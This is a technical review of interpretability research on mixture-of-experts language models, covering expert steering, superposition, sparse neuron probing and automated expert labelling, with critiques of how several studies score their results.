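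The pair then tested whether the experts' labels predict the model's behaviour. Given "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the model gave *brain* a probability of 15.6%. Removing one expert in the seventh layer cut this to 3.9%. Overwriting the output direction of a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

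They could also steer the model. Their router assigns each token a position in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose centres are closest in angle. Shifting the position towards the centre of an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, some of which had nothing to do with time. For a geographic expert, the median increase was 56% over 39 prompts. The effects were weaker for several other categories, including 19% for legal words and 3% for social ones. Steering also worked in a model with a linear router, but they had to run test prompts to find the right experts.

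Blocking the router from selecting the temporal expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking the geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this control is weak because the router selects only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert was probably not running anyway. A better control would have blocked a different expert that the router had selected.

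Ternovtsii and Bilak also report that the same token goes to 86% different experts depending on its meaning. The figure comes from one word, "bank", in one pair of contexts, a muddy river bank and a central bank. Each layer of the model they used selects experts in three rounds of four. They measured overlap as the number of shared experts divided by the number that appear in either set, and got 14.3% in the first two rounds and 33.3% in the third. Two sets of four that share one expert contain seven different experts, which gives an overlap of 1/7, or 14.3%, so the 86% figure corresponds to three of the four experts changing. Without a comparison between two sentences about river banks, it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to meaning.

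Steering towards two experts at once worked much better when they were in different layers. Steering towards only the temporal expert in the fifth layer raised the probability of time words by 567%. Steering towards both it and a number expert in the last layer still raised that probability by 513%, and the effect on number words fell only from 19% to 18%. Steering towards the temporal expert and a geographic expert in the same layer raised the probability of time words by only 41%, and the rise in place words fell from 44% to 35%.

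The two researchers attribute the clash to the steering method. Moving a token's position changes its similarity to every expert in that layer, so two shifts in the same layer disturb each other's routing, while shifts in separate layers mostly do not. They found little sign that the experts' own outputs conflict, so the result may not apply to methods that switch individual experts on directly. It also rests on one pair of shifts in the same layer and one pair in separate layers.

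### From small experts to wide ones

Experts that are numerous and small should align with concepts for two reasons. With more experts, the router can divide text more finely, so each expert receives a narrower range of tokens. A smaller expert can also do fewer different things with its tokens. Monet and the rank-1 models have both advantages, while large models have gained only the first.

| Model | Total parameters | Experts per layer | Neurons per expert | Parameters per expert |
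|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 models | 76–84 million | 1,024 | 1 | 2,048 |
| Anchor models, smaller | 295 million | 256 | 256 | 0.26 million |
| Anchor model, largest | 559 million | 256 | 512 | 0.52 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion | 64 | 1,024 | 6.3 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 896 | 3,072 | 33 million |

A K3 expert has about 16,000 times as many parameters as a rank-1 expert. It can write in up to 3,072 independent directions instead of one, so it doesn't promote a fixed list of tokens. If only 15% of rank-1 experts are clearly monosemantic, the rank-1 results give little reason to expect monosemanticity in experts this wide. Ternovtsii and Bilak make no claim about full-width experts or models with billions of parameters.

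Their anchor models are a closer match, since the largest has experts half as wide as OLMoE's. But a four-layer model trained only on Wikipedia probably represents far fewer features than a frontier model, so each of its experts has fewer to represent.

The argument about width and sparsity does apply to K3's neurons. A routed layer has about 2.75 million neurons, and at most 1.8% of them run for any token. By Yang and colleagues' reasoning, this should make the neurons more interpretable, but it doesn't imply that the 3,072 neurons in one expert relate to the same concept.

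The anchor experiments include a small test of whether adding experts without changing their width makes each one more coherent. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained models with 128 and 256 experts per layer, each expert having 256 neurons. They used an independent embedding model to measure how similar an expert's top 20 tokens are to one another. Doubling the number of experts changed this score from 0.362 to 0.363 under one training schedule and from 0.329 to 0.328 under another, although the larger models predicted text better. These results give no sign that extra experts alone improve coherence, but the measure is crude and each score comes from a single run.

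Comparing Monet with OLMoE suggests the opposite, but the two models differ in more than the number of experts. Monet's experts are narrower and share parts. Its training objective also includes a penalty that shrinks as the router becomes more confident in one choice, which directly encourages specialisation.

Lasy and colleagues raise a practical objection to designs of this kind. They argue that MoE-X needs more experts than is compute-optimal (best for a fixed training budget), or at least more than strong open models use, which they say is typically 8 to 128 per layer. The objection fits Monet better than MoE-X, because MoE-X's chess ablation used only eight experts with two active, and its argument depends on the total number of neurons.

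The point about typical practice is out of date, since Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has 512 experts per layer and Kimi K3 has 896. The point about efficiency still applies to Monet. Its layers compute all 1,024 parts for every token and multiply the unselected ones by zero, because selecting experts token by token becomes impractical with so many combinations. This loses the computational savings that led developers to adopt MoE. The better of Monet's two 4.1-billion-parameter versions also averaged 51.1%, slightly below the 52.0% of a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters.

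Monet has about 290 times as many experts per layer as even K3, and its experts are far narrower. The recent growth in expert counts has therefore not brought large models much closer to the small experts these designs rely on.

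## Neurons inside experts as routing becomes sparser

Most large MoE models lack the very small experts described in the previous section, but their routing has become steadily sparser. Sparser routing alone might make the neurons inside each expert easier to interpret. The evidence comes from toy networks and probes of real models with up to 47 billion parameters.

### Superposition in toy networks

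Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Each number stands for one feature and is zero when the feature is absent. A dense network of this kind turns an input $x$ with $n$ entries into $m$ hidden values, where $m$ is smaller than $n$:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

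Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. Its length is about 1 if the network stores the feature and about 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing this sum by $m$ gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition. For example, three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane give a value of 3/2.

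In the MoE version, a router sends each input to $K$ of $N$ experts, and each expert $e$ has its own matrix $W^e$. The metric becomes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{N} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared lengths and $p_e$ measures how much the network uses expert $e$.

In the main comparison, every network had 100 features to store and 20 hidden dimensions in total. One network was dense, and the others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and selected 1, 2 or 5 of them respectively. The dense network had the most features per dimension. Networks with more experts had fewer, and the MoE networks tended towards one.

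Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to how routing partitions the features. In an MoE network, a feature shares space only with others in the same expert, whereas in a dense network it can interfere with any other feature. The dense network still reconstructed its inputs more accurately, because superposition let it store more features. So the MoE networks were cleaner partly because they stored fewer features. Their accuracy approached the dense network's as the number of experts grew.

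The paper attributes the effect to the ratio $K/N$, but this ratio hardly changed in the main comparison. It was 0.25 with 4 experts, 0.2 with 10 and 0.25 with 20. The number of experts and their width changed instead. In further tests on networks with two or three features, $K/N$ did fall, because the team increased the number of experts from one to two or three but still selected only one. Superposition fell too, but each added expert was as wide as the first, so total capacity also grew.

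The metric is also ambiguous. If $p_e$ is the probability of selecting expert $e$, these probabilities sum to $K$, so dividing by $K$ gives a proper average. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe $p_e$ as the expert's average weight after renormalisation, and such weights sum to 1. Dividing by $K$ would then halve the score of the network with 10 experts and reduce the score of the network with 20 to a fifth of its value, regardless of what the experts had learned.

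Low superposition also doesn't guarantee that each neuron responds to only one feature. Suppose a network with two neurons stores one feature along $(1, 1)$ and another along $(1, -1)$. The features do not interfere because their directions are at right angles, yet both neurons respond to both features. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge this and use "monosemantic" as shorthand for less superposition. Even in that sense, many experts were not monosemantic. In networks with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, 461 of 1,000 experts trained from a standard random start had no feature free of superposition.

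Lasy and colleagues develop the partition argument differently, noting that features that rarely occur together interfere least. A router can therefore reduce interference by putting unrelated features in the same expert. Sparse routing could then make individual neurons easier to interpret but give each expert a more mixed set of features.

In a later experiment on real text, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*) trained two five-layer language models, one dense and one MoE, on a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. They trained a crosscoder, a type of SAE that describes two models with one list of features, on the third layer of each. It found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the MoE model. They conclude that the MoE model has more specialised representations. However,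 the MoE-specific features were active more often than the shared ones, and the dense-specific features less often, which is hard to reconcile with narrower specialisation in the MoE model. The researchers had also not yet checked what the features mean.

### Probing one neuron at a time

Herbst and colleagues tested the neuron claim on real models with $k$-sparse probing, a method from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from a network's activations. A $k$-sparse probe may use only $k$ neurons. (The lower-case $k$ has nothing to do with $K$, the number of selected experts.) For a concept such as "inside a LaTeX superscript", the procedure is:

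1. Collect tokens that are inside a superscript ($y = 1$) and tokens that are not ($y = 0$).
2. Run the model on them and record the activation $h_j$ of every neuron $j$.
3. Score each neuron by how much its average activation differs between the two groups, $a_j = \lvert \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0] \rvert$, and keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts $y$ from those $k$ neurons alone.
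5. Test it on tokens that it has not seen and compute F1.

F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of true cases it finds. A probe that correctly flags 90 of 100 superscript tokens and wrongly flags 30 other tokens has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.82.

If the score is high at $k = 1$, one neuron is enough to detect the concept, and if it starts low and rises with $k$, the model has spread the concept over several neurons. A high score at $k = 1$ does not prove that the neuron is monosemantic, because it may also respond to things that the test tokens don't include. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random tokens. Few random tokens are names of other people, so a neuron for people in general would look like a neuron for politicians.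 They found many neurons that seemed dedicated to one concept, but wrote that conclusive statements about monosemanticity "remain methodologically out of reach".

### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues probed six MoE models with 7 to 47 billion parameters and six dense models with 1 to 12 billion. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of code and 10 properties of the text itself, such as containing a digit or a capital letter. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive. They fitted the probes on 75% of the tokens and tested them on the other 25%, with $k$ set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64.

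In the dense models, they probed every layer and reported the best one for each concept. In the MoE models, they probed every expert in every layer, using only the tokens routed to that expert, and reported the best expert.

The MoE models scored higher than the dense models in all four categories and for nearly every concept. The gap was widest at $k = 1$, where a single expert neuron often gave a near-perfect score. Dense models improved as the probes used more neurons. The absolute gap is modest, since the averages Herbst and colleagues plot for both kinds of model lie between about 0.8 and 1.

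Most comparisons matched an MoE model with a dense one that uses a similar number of parameters per token, so the MoE models might do better simply because they have more parameters in total. Herbst and colleagues tested this by comparing OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size that uses seven times as many parameters per token. OLMoE still scored higher, which they call strong evidence that sparse routing is the main cause.

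The comparison makes total parameters an unlikely explanation, but the two models also differ in neuron count. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, for a total of about 1.05 million. OLMo-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or about 350,000. In the previous section's chess experiments, more neurons per layer improved interpretability even in dense models.

Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, where $K/N$ is 0.25, beat its dense counterpart but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the ratio is about 0.06. Average scores were between roughly 0.90 and 1 for all the ratios tested. Herbst and colleagues infer from this trend that the industry's move to sparser routing is making models more monosemantic.

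### Selection and class balance

Part of this pattern could arise by chance, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues had 36 layers to choose from in the dense Qwen3-4B but 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The expert scores are also noisier because each expert receives only one token in 16 on average. Out of 5,000 tokens, that leaves about 312 per expert, of which 78 are for testing.

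Suppose that every probe in every model has a true accuracy of 85%. If the experts' results are independent and each expert receives an average share of the tokens, the best score should come out as follows:

| Model | Layers or experts searched | Test tokens for each | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 36 | 1,250 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 312 | 0.90 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 | 0.93 |
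| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 0.98 |

In this example, the MoE models score higher than the dense one, and sparser routing scores higher than denser routing, even though no neuron is better than any other. The calculation is only an illustration, since it uses accuracy instead of F1, and real experts receive uneven and partly overlapping shares of tokens. It shows that the procedure favours sparse models even when the neurons are equally good, but not that the published results are noise.

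Class balance is a separate problem. Herbst and colleagues started with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, but the router does not preserve that balance. Imagine an expert that receives 45% of the positive tokens and 5% of the negative ones. It ends up with 1,125 positives and 125 negatives, so the share of positives, $p$, is 0.9. A probe that ignores its neuron and always answers "yes" then has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, which gives

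$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{1.8}{1.9} \approx 0.95$$

A dense model has no router to filter the tokens, so $p$ stays at 0.5 and the same trivial strategy scores only 0.67. Picking the best expert makes the problem worse, because the search will tend to find experts with a high $p$, whose scores would reflect how well the router sorts tokens rather than how well the neuron does.

An always-"yes" probe also scores the same at every $k$, so it would produce the flat, high curves that Herbst and colleagues interpret as a sign of monosemantic neurons. The curves therefore don't show whether the neurons are monosemantic or the probes always answer "yes".

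Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router already acts as a coarse filter, and present the best score as an upper bound for both kinds of model. But they don't report the share of each class among the tokens routed to each expert, or a minimum number of tokens per expert. They also don't describe using separate data to choose the best expert or running a control with shuffled labels. In an appendix, they count the experts that score within 95% of the best for each concept. A high count would make it less likely that the best score is a chance outlier, but imbalanced classes could also produce a high count.

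Researchers could address these problems fairly simply by choosing the expert on one set of tokens and reporting its score on another, and by rebalancing the classes within each expert. They could also use a measure that gives no credit for always answering "yes", such as the Matthews correlation coefficient. Gurnee and colleagues tried this coefficient on their dense models and got largely the same results as with F1, but dense models have no router to skew the class balance.

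Even a clean result would need careful interpretation, because a dense neuron is judged on how well it picks out a concept from all the tokens in the sample, while an expert's neuron is judged only on the tokens its expert receives. This restriction is reasonable for describing what the neuron does when it runs, but it hides how far the concept is spread across experts. If a router sends an eighth of all commas to one expert, a neuron there that detects commas perfectly has a recall of only 0.125 over the full sample and an F1 of at most 0.22. An auditor would have to look in many experts to find everything the model does with commas.

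The 58 concepts, which include parts of speech, digits and code comments, are also common and easy to define. Gurnee and colleagues note that in toy networks the most frequent and important features get dedicated neurons, while the long tail of rarer ones stays in superposition, so these concepts are more likely than most to have dedicated neurons. They are also few compared with the 131,072 features per layer in the SAEs that Lasy and colleagues used for gpt-oss-20b.

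Sparse routing probably makes neurons somewhat cleaner, since the evidence from both the toy networks and the chess models supports this and doesn't rely on the search over thousands of experts. How large the effect is in real language models, and how it depends on $K/N$, is much less certain.

### Extending the trend to larger models

When Herbst and colleagues extend their findings to DeepSeek-V3, they assume that $K/N$ matters most and that changes in size, depth and training do not cancel its effect.

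The data can't establish that $K/N$ explains the difference in scores, because the models differ in other ways too. Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each and Qwen3-30B-A3B's have 768, so the sparser model also has much narrower experts. The two models also come from different developers and differ in depth, and the team ran Mixtral with its weights compressed to 8 bits. A better comparison would be between OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, which both have a $K/N$ of 0.125 but have 1,024 and 2,880 neurons per expert, respectively. If their scores differed, $K/N$ could not be the whole explanation.

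Kimi K3's routing is more than three times as sparse as that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its experts have four times as many neurons. If sparse routing makes neurons clean, K3's should be cleaner than any that Herbst and colleagues tested, but if narrow experts are responsible, K3's could be less clean.

The assumption about size is that larger models do not fill their extra neurons with extra features. The toy networks can't test this, because they had 100 features to store regardless of the number of experts. Gurnee and colleagues compared dense models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models used fewer neurons to represent a concept, which favours the optimistic view. But some concepts gained a dedicated neuron in larger models, some split into finer concepts, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

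The best layer's score also doesn't show how the typical layer scores, and it can rise as models get deeper even if most layers stay the same. Gurnee and colleagues inferred that the first quarter of layers in their dense models contain substantially more superposition than the rest. If K3 follows the same pattern, the same would be true of 23 of its routed layers, which contain more than 20,000 experts, and a best-layer score would not reveal it.

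Training could matter because the features that share an expert depend on how the router learned to distribute tokens. DeepSeek-V3 balances its experts mainly with score biases, and a different method could produce a different mix of features in each expert. The six MoE models vary in their training, which gives some reason to expect the basic advantage over dense models to hold across training methods, but no reason to expect the trend to continue at a particular rate.

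There is no known neuron-level test on a larger MoE model, though one may exist. The 2026 crosscoder experiment used five-layer models, and Lasy and colleagues studied routing rather than the neurons inside experts. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and they say some superposition probably remains.

Repeating the study on K3 would require more tokens per concept as well as more memory. With 5,000 tokens per concept, an average K3 expert would receive about 89, leaving 22 for testing. A probe with a true accuracy of 85% would classify all 22 correctly about 2.8% of the time, so if the probes for all 82,432 experts had that accuracy, about 2,300 would score perfectly by chance. Giving each expert as many test tokens as a dense layer had in the original study would take about 280,000 tokens per concept.

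## Describing a whole expert in words

Even if every neuron in an expert were clean, an auditor would have to read hundreds or thousands of them to understand that expert. A one-sentence description of the whole expert would be much quicker to use. Herbst et al. and Lasy et al. each built a system in which language models write such descriptions and other language models test them. The two teams studied models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and disagree about whether an expert has a single role, as discussed in the first section.

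### Labels from an expert's strongest passages

Herbst and colleagues label an expert from the text where it writes most strongly to the residual stream. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, papers and other documents, taking one snippet of 32 tokens from each document.
2. Score each snippet by the largest value of $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$ on any of its tokens, and keep the top 40 snippets for each expert.
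3. Show 20 of these to a language model, with the expert's tokens marked and the three vocabulary tokens that the expert promotes most at each peak. The language model writes a label of 3 to 12 words.
4. Show a second language model the label, 10 of the remaining snippets, and 10 snippets on which other experts in the same layer were active. It decides whether the marked tokens in each snippet fit the label.
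5. Compute F1 from its answers.

They used Gemini 3 Flash Preview for both roles. They labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a 21-billion-parameter model from Baidu. This came to almost 1,100 experts. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the sparsest routing of the three, often scored above 0.9.

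Some labels are specific. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles birth years in parentheses, and one in OLMoE handles compounds that start with "self". Others describe almost nothing, such as "General functional and technical vocabulary across diverse semantic domains and contexts".

Many labels in early layers are also nearly interchangeable. In layer 1 of OLMoE, 22 of the 63 published labels begin with "Mid-word". One expert is labelled "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, technical terms, and complex identifiers", and the expert before it is labelled as handling mid-word tokens within proper nouns, specialised terminology or technical abbreviations.

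A high score does not rule this out. Suppose a label fits all ten of an expert's own snippets and also a third of the snippets from other experts in the layer. With $TP$ true positives, $FP$ false positives and $FN$ false negatives,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{20}{20 + 3.3 + 0} \approx 0.86$$

So a label that describes about 20 other experts in the layer equally well can still pass the 0.8 mark.

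Herbst and colleagues also examine five labels that failed, most of them because they were too narrow. An expert in layer 11 of OLMoE received a label about completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". In other passages, it continued "An" to "Answers", put a colon after the drive letter in a file path, and continued "n" to "npr.org". The scoring model recognised only three of the ten test passages, which gave an F1 of 0.46. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B received a label about philosophical, legal and logical propositions because its passages mentioned Murphy's Law and Socrates, but it ran on explanations of all kinds.

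The team's explanation is that the labelling model gave too much weight to the most prominent examples. This seems right for the Qwen expert. The OLMoE expert is harder to classify. "Continues a string from its first one or two characters" would cover most of its passages, but the expert could also be described as doing several unrelated things.

### Trigger words and target words

A label can fit the text an expert runs on without predicting the expert's effect. Herbst and colleagues therefore used the labels to make predictions about new sentences. Given only an expert's label, Gemini wrote sentences that each had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second *the* and the target is *room*. For an expert labelled as handling the rules of role-playing games, one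 sentence ends with "add your Strength" and the target is *modifier*.

The team then ranked all the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, which works like the logit lens but covers only the target word and adjusts for the model's final normalisation. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, expert 3 would rank first for the closing brace, because expert 1 adds nothing to that token's logit.

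The test covered ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE, with 20 sentences per expert. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight contributors to the target word. When the sentence was written for a different expert, the router left the labelled expert out 80% of the time.

The top-eight criterion is easy for a selected expert to meet. OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute zero, so any selected expert that raises the target word at all ranks in the top eight. The 80% figure is also unremarkable, since the router does not select the average expert for 87.5% of tokens. It is more informative that the router consistently selected an expert on sentences written from its label. The first-place rankings also show that many of these experts promote the expected word.

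Direct attribution also ignores whatever later layers do with an expert's output. The test did not involve deleting experts, so it provides weaker causal evidence than Ternovtsii and Bilak's deletions in much smaller models. It also cannot show that a label is complete, because an expert labeled as handling game rules would pass the test on sentences about game rules even if it also handled tax law.

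### The case for narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that experts are neither specialists in broad subjects nor simple token detectors. They find experts for word endings in early layers, for syntax and then subject knowledge in deeper layers, and for formatting in late layers. Some experts seem extremely specialised. One in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian administrative geography (provinces divided into counties, and counties into districts) and promotes place names and stock phrases from census reports.

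They support this view with the divergence measure mentioned in the first section. Let $P$ be the distribution of an expert's tokens over the vocabulary clusters and $Q$ the average distribution for its layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

$$S = \tfrac12 D(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac12 D(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P + Q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. The score is 0 if the expert's distribution matches its layer's average and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. For example, if 80% of an expert's promoted tokens fall in a cluster that receives 10% on average, and the rest fall elsewhere, the expert scores about 0.40. The team computed two scores for each expert, one from the tokens routed to it and one from the tokens it promotes.

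| OLMoE expert | Label F1 | Input score, 10 → 5,000 clusters | Output score, 10 → 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.35 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.82 | 0.03 → 0.10 | 0.11 → 0.42 |
| Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.88 | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.03 → 0.13 |

The LaTeX and role-playing experts fit the idea of a task expert well. The role-playing expert mostly receives ordinary words such as *and*, *of* and *into*, but promotes distinctive ones such as *raid*, *spell* and *dungeon*.

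On closer inspection, the team found that the names expert responds to letter sequences such as *iy*, *uru* and *awa*, which are common in transliterated names but also occur in the name of the website GuruFocus. They describe it as a detector of letter patterns with little sensitivity to meaning. Its label still scored 0.88 because, in the passages that activate the expert most strongly, the letter patterns mostly occur in names. An auditor who trusted the score would misunderstand what this expert detects.

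### The superposed specialisation hypothesis

Lasy and colleagues call a fine-grained category of text a micro-domain. Medical text contains micro-domains such as anatomy, diseases and procedures. Each expert has to handle several micro-domains, so the question is which ones share an expert.

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert specialises in a disjoint collection of micro-domains that are not closely related, which they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. They favour it over the domain specialisation hypothesis, under which related micro-domains share an expert, giving the expert a subject such as medicine.

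Their interference argument from the previous section is that unrelated features can share an expert with few errors. For example, few passages mention both bruises and diodes, so an expert can use the same neurons for both and apply a different transformation to each. Features for bruises and fractures would often be active at once, so sharing neurons would cause errors.

This argument leaves out a benefit of grouping similar inputs. Bruises and fractures may need much of the same processing, and an expert that handles both could learn that processing once. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

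Lasy and colleagues argue that spreading each batch evenly over the experts splits subjects across experts when batches are small. But by their figures, OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which would contain many subjects, so the argument is weak for OLMoE unless its developers measured the load over smaller parts of each batch. The batch size for gpt-oss-20b is unreported. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), routing was diffuse, with no clear match between tasks and experts, even without a balancing loss. So load balancing may contribute to mixed experts, but it is probably not necessary for them.

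### How mixed is an expert's list of features?

The main evidence for the hypothesis is the cluster count reported in the first section, in which an expert's 20 most predictive SAE features fell into about 11 clusters on average. The figure of about 16.6 for random assignment comes from

$$50\,\big(1 - (49/50)^{20}\big) \approx 16.6$$

which assumes 50 clusters of equal size. Real clusters are rarely equal. If half of all features fell into just 5 of the 50 clusters, random assignment would give about 13.4. The experts might therefore be closer to random than the published comparison suggests, which would favour Lasy and colleagues. They could check by shuffling the real features among experts and counting again.

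Two other choices may make experts look more mixed than they are. The count gives the twentieth feature as much weight as the first, so an expert that mostly handles chemistry but also handles a dozen minor topics would still occupy many clusters. The team also clustered written explanations of the features by similarity of wording, so open brackets in chemical formulas and in Python could easily end up in different clusters, even if the expert does the same thing with both.

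This second point matters for the disagreement because it means the cluster count cannot show whether an expert performs one operation on varied inputs. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts may group inputs that need similar transformations, and leave the question to future work.

As further support, they report that a simple classifier reading all 128 active SAE features on each token predicts expert selection in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b with an average F1 of 0.73. The average F1 is 0.19 with only the strongest feature and 0.27 with eight features. Routing clearly depends on many features at once, but a coherent domain would also involve many features. An expert for dates, for example, might depend on separate features for months, weekdays, years and ordinals.

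Herbst and colleagues' divergence scores have the opposite limitation, because they measure how distinctive an expert is, not how coherent it is. If the 5,000 vocabulary clusters were assigned at random to OLMoE's 64 experts, about 78 each, and each expert promoted only tokens from its own clusters, no expert would have a theme, but each would score about 0.94. With only 10 broad clusters, each expert's random collection would average out and its score would be close to zero. Herbst and colleagues take low scores with broad clusters and high scores with narrow ones as support for task experts, but superposed specialisation would produce the same pattern.

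### How RouterInterp works

RouterInterp, Lasy and colleagues' method, tries to describe all the main parts of an expert's mixture instead of looking for one theme.

**Selecting features.** For each token, the method measures how far an expert's router score is above or below the cut-off for selection. This margin is $m_i = s_i - \tau_i$, where $s_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $K$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects the expert when the margin is positive. In the four-expert example from the first section, the scores were 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, with $K = 2$. For expert 3, the second-highest score among the other experts is 0.5, so its margin is $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

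The method then estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the margin:

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^\top \nabla_x m_i$$

where $z_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ on that token and $d_f$ is its direction in the SAE's decoder. If a feature contributes 0.7 to expert 3's margin, removing it would leave a margin of about −0.2, and expert 2 would take expert 3's place.

A feature scores high for an expert if its positive contributions are larger on tokens routed to that expert than on other tokens. The method assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert.

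**Collecting examples.** For each selected feature, the method gathers passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, along with passages where the feature is active but the router does not select it. Comparing the two sets helps to show what else affects whether the router selects the expert. For example, if an expert runs on some opening parentheses but not others, the comparison may reveal that it runs only on those that follow a function name.

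A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the examples grouped by feature, merges groups that show the same pattern, and writes one description of the whole expert. For a randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description covers words for physical injuries such as "bruised", technical and structured writing, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

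**Scoring.** Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the description and 100 new passages. The router selected the expert at least once in 15 of these passages and never in the other 85. GPT-5.6 Luna judges whether the marked tokens match one of the patterns in the description. Overlap in words or topic alone does not count as a match.

The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for looking up an expert's 100 most frequent tokens. Lasy and colleagues reported a 57% improvement over token statistics on gpt-oss-20b in their conference abstract and about 65% in the later version of the paper.

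The descriptions still leave a lot unexplained. With a slightly different SAE that gave almost the same F1, precision on gpt-oss-20b was 0.47 and recall was 0.64. If the expert runs on 15 out of 100 passages, an auditor using the description to predict which ones would find about 10 of the 15 and wrongly flag about 11 others, so about half of the flagged passages would be wrong.

This may be partly because some entries in a description are very broad. The entry for technical and structured writing in the example above includes code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terminology. Lasy and colleagues instruct the language model to avoid catch-all phrases, but a description based on 45 features has to compress them. Going from 25 features to 45 made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer and raised the score by only about 0.03.

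On 150 examples from 25 experts, the scoring model agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This suggests that the model can reasonably substitute for a person in applying a description, but it doesn't show whether the description is right.

### The same labels under two tests

Lasy and colleagues also reran the Herbst method with their own scoring. The method averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The original study had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. On OLMoE, the method did worse than the token lookup, and 19% of the experts scored exactly zero because their labels were so narrow.

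Much of this drop comes from the share of positive examples. Always answering "yes", the trivial strategy from the previous section, scores 0.67 on a balanced test but only 0.26 when 15% of the examples are positive. The table shows how the scores of four imaginary descriptions change when only this share changes.

| Description | Share of positives accepted | Share of negatives accepted | F1 at 10 positive, 10 negative | F1 at 15 positive, 85 negative |
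|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "active" | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Vague | 100% | 33% | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Fairly good | 90% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Very narrow | 30% | 0% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The same description could thus score 0.86 on the balanced test and between 0.5 and 0.6 on the other. RouterInterp's scores are about that low, so its results are closer to the original Herbst results than they look from the headline numbers. The share of positives doesn't fully explain the rerun's 0.31 and 0.38. The rerun also used a scoring model that was stricter about what counts as a match, and its passages came from a different part of each expert's work.

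Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested their labels on each expert's 40 strongest snippets, which contain at most 1,280 tokens in total. If tokens were spread evenly across experts, each OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens in their sample, so the labels describe at most about 0.5% of the tokens that the average expert processed. Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions on passages containing any token routed to the expert, even if the expert's output for that token was small.

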